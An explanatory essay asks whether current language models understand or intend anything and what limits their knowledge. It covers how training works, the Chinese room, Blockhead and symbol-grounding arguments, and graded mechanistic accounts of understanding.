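# Whether Current AI Systems Understand or Intend Anything, and What Limits Their Knowledge

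## The claims, and how a language model is built

A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it) that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, resulting in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two claims about these systems are so common that people often make them without defending them. One is that a language model understands nothing and intends nothing. The other is that it knows only what people have publicly written down, which is a small part of what people know.

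### Who makes the claims, and who disputes them

The ethicist David Leslie argued in 2023 that language models do not understand language because they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". He wrote that they therefore "lack the basic capacities for intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology", meaning that they share no point of view with anyone, attach no meaning to words and have no notion of what exists. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) quote Leslie and disagree in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They argue that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing, since evolution's objectives amount to staying alive and reproducing, yet animals that evolved under them defend territory and form social bonds.

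People who deny that models understand anything also tend to deny that they intend anything. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the default sceptical view, that crediting a model with beliefs or desires is a category error, and associate it with the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold close to the opposite view. They argue that we say every day, and mean literally, that a model answered a question. Answering is an act, and on their account we can't accept that a model performs it while denying that the model has the beliefs and intentions that make the act coherent.

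In *The LLM Training Corpus is a Small Subset of All Knowledge*, Skycak says of the training text, "It's just the stuff that's been written down publicly. Most knowledge hasn't been." He thinks the rest comes from working directly on messy problems. Others point to particular gaps. CleanTechnica (2025) reports the view of Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a doctoral student at Cornell, that "huge swathes of human knowledge are missing from the internet", including oral histories and less dominant languages. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from gravitational-wave physics. Physicists in a 2014 study explained how they had chosen to ignore a fringe paper. Their choice rested largely on tacit knowledge (what people know or can do without having put it into words) that they had built up by talking to one another in closed groups.

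Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. This conflicts less than it seems to with the argument about the physicists' conversations, because she uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition. On that definition, tacit knowledge is roughly an unstated rule inside a system that is the common cause of many separate performances. A model could have a lot of tacit knowledge in this sense without having had access to any of the physicists' conversations.

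### Three questions

The two claims run together matters that can come apart. Does the system understand? Does it intend anything? Where does its knowledge end?

In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests models for understanding, gives the example of someone who wants to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball and a stove pot on some grass, and asks a language model what order to put them in. Vafa says the model gets it right, although the question was presumably not in its training data. One could reasonably take the answer as a sign that the model understands something about how objects roll and rest on each other. It is much weaker evidence that the model wants the marble to stay up, or wants anything, though Cappelen and Dever would insist that it at least meant to answer. The model also plainly lacks some knowledge about the tower, such as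 how soft this particular ball is or how to let go of a marble without setting it rolling, which a child would pick up in ten tries but probably could not explain.

A system could also be said to intend something without understanding it. A chess program consistently plays for checkmate, but few people would say that it understands what a king is.

Whether understanding feels like anything to a machine is a separate question. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* sets it aside, arguing that we have no way of checking, and considers how machines process information instead. Separating the two questions is sensible, though some accounts of understanding don't allow it.

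### Predicting the next token

Leslie's description is a description of how models work, so it is worth knowing how they do work.

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The parts need not mean anything. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. Millière and Buckner point out that attention lets the network connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

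The quantities that fix how all this arithmetic goes are the weights. They start out random. Training is the process of adjusting them so that the probabilities improve, and to do that one needs a score. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the beginning of the sentence, look up the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do the same for the other tokens and average. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the sum looks like this:

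| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability assigned | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average is about 2.93. Engineers call it the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity, about 19, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if 19 tokens were equally likely. An optimisation program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. If this raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.05 to 0.10, the last entry in the table would fall from 3.00 to 2.30.

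Pretraining means doing this over a huge amount of text and computer code, often trillions of words. To produce text afterwards, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the end of the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back to the model and repeats. Given "To be or not to", a trained model will assign most of the probability to "be".

OpenAI has published some of its models' scores on computer code that it had kept out of training. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.40 on the correct token. Code is far more predictable than everyday remarks. The gain looks tiny, but GPT-4 could make productive use of written step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI says that transformative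 abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared when the log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Nobody could have predicted those abilities from the score, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes.

### From completing text to answering questions

Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may well continue with a second quiz question, since quiz questions often come in lists. Post-training turns it into a model that answers the question.

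Developers generally begin by collecting prompts paired with good responses. They train the model on these, still by predicting tokens, until it reliably responds to an instruction instead of extending it. The model then produces several responses, and people rank them or label them for how well they match the behaviour the developers want. A further round of training makes the preferred sort of response more likely. In this round, the score depends on how people judged whole responses, not on whether the model predicted the next token of an existing text.

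Training on checked tasks moves further from imitation. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Training then strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Raschka says most of the field's attention had gone to it. The method requires a way to recognise a good solution, but nobody needs to have written one out, which matters for the question of where a model's knowledge ends.

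Recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Since each new token goes back in as input, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve problems whose steps have to be done in order, which a single pass through the network's layers cannot do. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* describes reasoning models as central to the past two years' improvements. However, the written reasoning is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and some in which models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning.

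Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, thinks that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Millière and Buckner tend to give post-training more weight, stressing that it optimises a model for functions beyond predicting the next token. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that pretraining minimises prediction error, that a model only predicts tokens. Pachocki's own caveats give them some support. In a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, he says that written reasoning does not lower perplexity at all, "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities".

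The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as a new ability. A model might produce a correct proof once in ten thousand attempts before post-training and nearly every time afterwards. One person will say that the ability was there all along, and another that one success in ten thousand is hardly an ability. Either way, Leslie's sentence describes the objective of pretraining fairly well but leaves out the rest of the process. He may still be right about understanding, but his conclusion does not follow from the word "predict" alone.

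### What the model stores, and what it is given

When training ends, the weights stop changing. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes the model's store of knowledge as frozen from then on. Given only a question, a model generates its answer from the weights. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary search engine, which returns documents. The model holds what it retained from its training data as adjustments spread over billions of numbers, not as files it can look up.

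The context, by contrast, is everything the model is given to work with: the question, the conversation so far, and any documents or images the user has supplied. Many models accept pictures and sound, which the software converts into tokens as it does text. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a context of 1,000,000 tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Its weights should therefore hold nothing about August 2026, but a user could paste in several long books' worth of material about that month and get answers drawn from it. Doing so doesn't change the weights, so in a new conversation without the material, the model's knowledge again stops at June.

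Tools add information to a model's context. Suppose someone asks when the local library closes. A model relying on its weights alone can only guess, perhaps based on an old web page in its training data. If it has a search tool, it can produce a specially formatted request. Ordinary software detects the request, runs the search and puts the text it finds into the context, and the model continues from there. A tool can also be a calculator, a company's database or a thermometer.

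The claim that models know only the public record is at least plausible for a model's weights, depending on what the training data contains, but it is false for a working system with someone's private files in its context. The claim's more careful defenders recognize this. In *The Tacit Dimension*, a programmer who writes as cekrem grants that an AI coding assistant can consult a project's notes and definitions, but complains that it cannot consult the many conventions a team has never recorded. A team can write its conventions down in an afternoon and put them in the context, and the complaint then no longer applies to those conventions. His other example is a programmer's half-conscious sense that a piece of code "wants to be split in two" when no line of it is wrong. This is harder to answer, because it isn't obvious what one would write down.

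### Agents

An agent, as engineers use the word, is a language model with tools and permission to take many steps. The model is the same, but a surrounding program, often called a harness, runs it in a loop. If the task is to find out why a company's website has stopped taking payments, the harness starts by putting the task and a list of available tools into the context. The model produces a request to open the error log, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the context. The model then produces some reasoning and a request to change a line of code. The harness makes the change, runs the tests and adds the result. This continues until the model produces a message that the work is done or the loop reaches a limit someone has set.

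An agent can therefore act on the world, and its later actions can depend on what happened earlier. Philosophers require more than this for agency. A system can meet the engineering definition whether it has an intention or merely produces one plausible step after another, so the label "agent" is not evidence that it intends anything.

Among the strongest of these systems, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating an ordinary computer, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, according to Anthropic figures collected by TecAdmin. OpenAI says one of its models has begun to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Both companies are reporting on products they sell, but even if they overstate the results somewhat, the systems they describe are well beyond the chatbots of 2023, when Leslie was writing.

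## Deciding what is meant by understanding

In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The split may reflect thin evidence, but it may also mean that the researchers had different questions in mind, since the statement doesn't define "non-trivial". Mitchell and Krakauer report the survey in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023) and complain that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, though both sides hold strong intuitions about it. Krakauer was blunter in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023), where he said it wasn't clear that researchers who affirm or deny understanding agree on what it is.

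*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of their own and end by calling for one that allows for "different modes of understanding". They do say that human understanding seems to work through compact mental models of cause and effect, which let people predict, generalise and think about how things might have gone otherwise. A large part of the dispute is whether understanding consists of having such models or whether they are only how humans happen to achieve it.

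### A system and a target

*Machine understanding* (2026), by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from philosophy, psychology and computer science, sorts out the definitions already in use. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The question "Do language models understand language?" is hardly well defined until someone specifies both. The system might be every network of a certain type or one particular product, and the target might be the meanings of words or the syntax of English.

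Accounts of understanding can be divided into two families. On a model-based account, understanding something consists in what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how that thing works. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, whatever goes on inside. The ability-based view draws heavily on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it properly in different situations, and there is no further fact to look for in their head.

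Either account can include further requirements, such as the right causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex. It has never met Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who feels that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on history, because its internal state and abilities are the same with respect to both.

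The other possible requirement is subjective experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "you don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't felt love, even if she knows the word. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding in general needs consciousness. Chen and colleagues also raise an intermediate possibility, that understanding love consists of having an internal model of it, but that feeling love is the only way to acquire that model.

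With these distinctions, a person can consistently answer yes if understanding is defined by ability and no if it requires experience. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, credits models with "functional understanding", roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential kind that people have.

### Two programs that predict a fall

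Chen and colleagues test each account on two imaginary programs. Given a time in seconds, each program returns how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a finite table of measured falls. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real object falls a little less far. LOOK-UP's measured entries can therefore be more accurate. On the same test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%.

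Two imaginary colleagues, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree about every fact of the case but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because she thinks that performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because he thinks that the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION captures something about why the distances come out as they do.

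On a model-based account, Dr Decode is right. EQUATION contains the rule that doubling the time always quadruples the distance. The numbers in LOOK-UP's table may roughly follow the same rule, but nothing in the program represents or uses it. EQUATION's small errors need not count much against it. Physicists get a lot of their understanding from idealized models such as frictionless planes, although philosophers dispute whether the false parts of these models contribute to that understanding.

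On an ability-based account, the result depends on which ability matters. If it is the ability to do well on that particular test, LOOK-UP wins by seven points. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP fails. An ability-based account that requires success on new cases therefore also favours EQUATION, and we can establish this without looking inside either program.

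A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to average the two nearest entries. Ignoring air resistance, the entries for two and three seconds would be 19.6 and 44.1 metres, and their average, 31.9, is close to the correct distance for 2.5 seconds. The patched program still fails for times beyond the end of the table, but it is no longer just a table, because it contains a crude assumption about how falling works. Few people think a language model is literally a table, so the realistic question about a given answer is usually how much structure of this kind was used to produce it.

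The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to say what would happen if things were different. Someone could change g to 1.6 in EQUATION and learn that an object on the Moon falls about 3.2 metres in two seconds. Someone using LOOK-UP would have to measure the fall on the Moon to find this out.

If understanding requires the right history, LOOK-UP has a stronger case than it has had so far. Its entries came from real objects falling through air, which might support an understanding of how those objects fall on Earth, though hardly of gravity. The example leaves open where EQUATION's formula came from, but measurements presumably shaped it at some point. Requiring subjective experience doesn't separate the programs, because there is no reason to think either has any. The comparison is also only about which program understands more. A pocket calculator could run EQUATION,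 and many people would say that neither program understands anything.

### What understanding is, and what is evidence of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether a score constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it, and people often shift between the two views. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 can score in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Few people think that legal understanding is just a high score on the exam. A high score is a good sign of understanding in law students because those who do well usually have the relevant knowledge and experience and can apply them to new problems. A language model may score well without having that knowledge and experience or being able to apply them, and the same score is then a weaker sign of understanding.

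BERT, an early language model, scored well on a test of reasoning without understanding the arguments in it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the test, in which BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT did nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the test to remove this cue, BERT did about as well as random guessing. It is much more sensible to call the original score bad evidence of understanding than to say that it constituted understanding, which would mean that BERT understood the arguments until somebody changed the wording. Most researchers do treat scores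 as evidence of some wider ability.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. Even if the model scored 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, it might have done so by relying on superficial cues. The doctor could check how the model has done on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what disease the patient has, which she is still trying to find out. So she needs to know something about how the model arrives at its answers.

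Queloz and Beckmann think she could not do this without talking about understanding. If she says that models only match patterns, she still has to separate pattern-matching that tracks the causes of disease from pattern-matching that doesn't, and they argue that this brings the concept back under another name. They are right that she needs the distinction, but their argument seems less damaging to sceptics than they suggest. Sceptics can accept the distinction, call the good kind "reliable processing", and still deny that models have whatever else they take "understanding" to mean.

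### One claim, step by step

Chen and colleagues recommend five steps: name the system, name the target, choose the notion of understanding, check that the evidence suits both that notion and the breadth of the claim, and only then answer. A good test case is the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku understands pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Anthropic has since released far stronger models, but researchers have traced how Haiku answered one medical question, and such evidence is still rare.

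Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. They had the model complete a sentence naming the one other symptom to ask about. According to Queloz and Beckmann, its leading answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both fit pre-eclampsia, which the prompt didn't name. The researchers found a representation of pre-eclampsia inside the model that linked the symptoms in the prompt to these answers. When they suppressed it, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the model's rival diagnosis, a biliary disorder.

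What is the system? Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which one can specify it:

- A base system is the underlying technique, in this case the type of neural network. (It is not the "base model" that pretraining produces.)
- A trained system is a particular model with its weights fixed, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- An embedded system is that model with access to something further while it works, such as a medical database or a doctor's step-by-step instructions.
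- A distributed system is the model and the doctor taken together, who might understand a case as a pair when Haiku alone does not.

The experiment tested the trained system. Lin argues that several misconceptions about language models come from overlooking distinctions like these, including the one between pretraining and the deployed product.

The original claim covers too much. Understanding pre-eclampsia would include knowing its causes, usual course and treatment, but the experiment concerned only which further symptoms go with it.

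For this narrower target, the evidence is good on a model-based account, since the link exists and suppressing it changed the answer. On an ability-based account, one sensible answer is very weak evidence. A good test would use hundreds of cases, including some with nearly the same symptoms in a woman who isn't pregnant. If understanding requires the right history, the question is whether learning from text by doctors who had seen patients is enough. If understanding nausea requires having felt sick, the experiment provides no evidence either way.

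The trace also covers only one answer to one prompt, and it only approximates the model's computation and leaves some of it unexplained. The evidence supports saying that Claude 3.5 Haiku, without tools, connected this patient's symptoms with pre-eclampsia and used the connection to choose a question. It doesn't yet support saying that Haiku understands pre-eclampsia, let alone that AI understands medicine. Queloz and Beckmann caution that a model can contain a sound mechanism and still answer the next question badly because other mechanisms override it. They would credit a model with understanding only where sound mechanisms are reliably active and control the answer.

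The procedure also narrows claims that AI systems lack understanding. "Language models don't understand medicine" is a claim about a base system, and a few embarrassing answers from one product cannot establish it.

### Understanding by degrees

A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round can count as understanding the orbit by classroom standards but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. Wei (2026) uses this example in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* to argue that someone who fails a stricter standard may still have some understanding. Keller and Eisenmann similarly criticize researchers who conclude that a model lacks a whole capacity because it fails a task that people can do. People also differ from one another in such capacities.

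*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a graded account of understanding for language models. It starts from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and it defines three tiers of understanding by the kind of connection a model has formed.

Conceptual understanding means having a single internal representation that covers the different ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had such a representation for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. It also affected the model's output. When researchers amplified it strongly enough, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge.

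State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such representations into facts and keeping track of those facts as they change. A model can complete "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball" merely because those words often occur together. It has this second kind of understanding if it completes the sentence by linking a representation of the man to a representation of the sport.

Principled understanding means having a compact procedure that covers many facts, so that the model needn't memorise each one separately. Queloz and Beckmann's example is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which uses the same internal mechanism to add numbers and to work out which month is six months after August.

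Each tier is supposed to build on the one before, but EQUATION doesn't fit that order neatly. It has a principle, but nothing in it could recognise a falling apple from a description, so it lacks the concepts that should come first. The order suits language models better, because their procedures have to work on representations they have already learned. But Beckmann and Queloz don't assign a whole model to a tier. The same model may use a general procedure for one question and rote memory or a superficial cue for the next, so one has to ask which mechanism it is using for a given task.

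All three tiers are model-based standards. A supporter of an ability-based account could accept every finding about them and regard them as explaining how a model comes to understand, not as what its understanding consists in. The evidence one should look for therefore varies with the standard:

| Standard | What would count as evidence | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | Success on new and altered cases, including questions about what would happen if something changed | A high score that depends on cues in the wording or on memorised answers |
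| Model-based | An internal state that mirrors the target and whose alteration changes the answer as predicted | An internal state that merely correlates with the target and has no effect on the answer |
| Right causal history, as an added requirement | A traceable connection from the target to the model, through its training data or its tools | Accurate answers of unknown origin |
| Subjective experience, as an added requirement | Unclear, since researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience | Fluent descriptions of feelings |
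| Conceptual understanding | One representation, or a close family of them, that responds to a thing across wordings, languages and images and affects the output | A response to one particular word or phrase |
| State-of-the-world understanding | A working link between representations that produces the fact | Repetition of a familiar sentence |
| Principled understanding | A compact procedure that also gives correct answers to unseen cases | Correct answers to any number of memorised cases |

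## Judging the arguments that text alone cannot give understanding

Several philosophers and linguists think they can show in advance that a system trained on text cannot understand anything, which would make this evidence irrelevant. Their arguments start either from what a computer does or from what text leaves out. The most famous dates from 1980, when no program could keep up a conversation for long.

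### The Chinese room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never states this. Supporters of what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that it understands nothing.

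Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook. The rules identify the Chinese characters only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and what he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese.

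The argument can be set out like this:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer running the program does.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, the man would understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough. Nor is running any other program, since a person could follow its rules in the same way.

Searle's conclusion is about programs, not machines in general. He thinks that brains are machines and that they understand things because of the causal powers of brain tissue, not because of any program they run.

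Defenders of the systems reply reject the third premise. They say the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle also thinks the reply would imply that minds are everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his remark that at some level of description his stomach processes information too.

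In the memorising response, Searle assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands, which isn't obvious. People's visual systems work out distances from small differences between the images in their two eyes, but most people have no idea how to do the calculation. Searle considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He answers that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows only that, so Searle seems to be begging the question here, as he accuses his opponents of doing.

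Supporters of the robot reply grant that the room lacks something and suggest that it lacks contact with the world. If the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for hamburgers would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered by putting the room inside the robot. The man receives the camera's signals as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but he is aware of neither fact. Searle added that the reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because its supporters no longer think that the program alone is enough. He is right about that, but the concession matters little if one wants to know about actual systems, which often do have cameras or other instruments attached. One can also still ask whether anything about the robot follows from the man's ignorance.

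Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the room is so persuasive because we picture a rulebook that somebody wrote in advance, in which only the rules connect the symbols for "mountain" and "river". A language model's rules instead come from training, and words with related meanings end up with related vectors. Kim also describes a small network that learned to do addition on a number circle, like adding hours on a clock. It arrived at a method that uses Fourier transforms, though nobody had put that method into its design or its training data.

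This wouldn't have persuaded Searle, who wrote that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. A man could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so at one a second he would take more than 6,000 years to produce each token. He would presumably know no more Chinese at the end. Still, intuitions about what a process lacks are much harder to trust at that scale than when a man is following a rulebook.

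Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle, and accepts that a system can track the structure of something without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. I think Searle established only that running a program does not by itself guarantee understanding. His stronger claim, that a computer's understanding is "zero", depends on an intuition about the whole system that his opponents don't share.

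### A machine that looks up every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is just a matter of behaviour. He states the view as carefully as he can for its supporters, saying that being intelligent in conversation means being disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition covers every sequence so that it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to think up clever questions. It also does without a human judge, because human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. One version took only two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

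Block's counterexample is a machine now nicknamed Blockhead. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the machine searches a giant database of all possible exchanges for what the user has typed and returns the matching reply. If Blockhead responds sensibly to everything but has no intelligence, then sensible responses are not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system arrives at its replies.

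Blockhead works like LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, but has no missing entries. This makes it awkward for ability-based accounts of understanding, because testing a system on new cases was supposed to show whether it only looks up answers, and Blockhead's table already covers every case.

One could reply that no such machine could exist, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote them. Block can accept both points, because an imaginary machine is enough for his argument about what intelligence is. But the impossibility matters when asking whether a real language model is a Blockhead. Schüle (2024) notes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words. Even if only one in 10²⁰ of these makes sense, 10³⁰ remain, which is a billion billion for every weight in a model with a trillion weights.

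Models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models have a limited capacity for this and produce text found nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner also describe a more careful sceptical position, that models can handle questions close enough to their training examples but tend to fail on questions further away. Experiments can test this claim about real systems, but the Blockhead thought experiment does not support it.

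Block's own conclusion seems right to me, and it counts against machines less than people sometimes assume. He doesn't require intelligent beings to think the way people do. He says that if we met Martians whose films we enjoyed and who wrote for our journals, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours.

### Words that lead only to other words

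Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because each entry only explains characters with more characters and never connects them to the things they refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to introduce what he called the symbol grounding problem. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe the problem as how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system, and not just parasitic on the meanings in our heads.

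Applied to language models, the argument is that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any word means. The reasoning is that knowing a word's meaning requires some connection between the word and the thing it stands for, and text connects words only to other words.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the argument that text alone cannot give understanding in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns which words tend to follow "tree", and in time it can imitate one of the islanders quite well. Then the other islander invents a catapult and sends a message about it. The octopus has no experience of catapults or of anything else on land, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot know what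 the message is about.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase *stochastic parrots* in 2021 to express much the same worry. As Millière and Buckner point out, their main concern was meaning, not rote memory, although people often use the phrase to mean that models repeat what they have read. Showing that a model writes new sentences doesn't answer this concern, because a system could combine words in new ways without any of them meaning anything to it.

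*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) traces the problem to the distributional hypothesis, the theory of language on which models rest. The linguist J. R. Firth summed it up in 1957: "You will know a word by the company it keeps!" In one early set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "queen" include "princess", "lady", "Elizabeth" and "king". They are neighbours because they appear in similar contexts, not because of any link to an actual queen. The essay concludes that models produce true sentences only by accident.

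People mostly wrote that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and a model writes it because they did, so "by accident" goes too far. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes a model's internal states, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. They add that one thing can represent another even if neither causes the other. A falling barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

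The octopus story includes a prediction that the octopus will be stuck when something new turns up. But a language model has given a sensible order for stacking a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot, so at least some questions about unfamiliar arrangements of objects can be answered from text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists did about things too small to see. They don't claim to know whether it could represent the catapult. The story also includes a claim about meaning, which is that the octopus wouldn't mean anything by "catapult" even if it coped perfectly well, so its performance couldn't refute this claim.

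Many models now take in pictures as well as text, so the argument's premise that they are trained only on text no longer holds for them. Goldstein and Levinstein call the challenge fragile for this reason. But someone who accepts Searle's answer to the robot reply will say that an image is only more symbols. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think models can represent the world, but they also hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for doing so. Both sides need to explain what connects words to things.

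### Inheriting meaning from other speakers

Suppose someone overhears the name "Ouagadougou" on a bus and thinks it is a river. If she later asks how long Ouagadougou is, she is still asking about the capital of Burkina Faso, even though she has never been there and what she believes about it is false. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained cases like this by a chain of speakers in which somebody named the place, others picked up the name from them, and her use of it continues the chain.

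Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models could belong to such chains. If ignorance and error don't stop the woman from referring to Ouagadougou, a model's lack of contact with the place need not stop it either, provided the model counts as part of the community that uses the name. Millière and Buckner report the main objection, that on Kripke's account a speaker must intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. It is unclear whether a model can intend this. Some philosophers have tried to do without the requirement. Steffen Koch thinks that a model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build models to continue past patterns of usage, and Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on.

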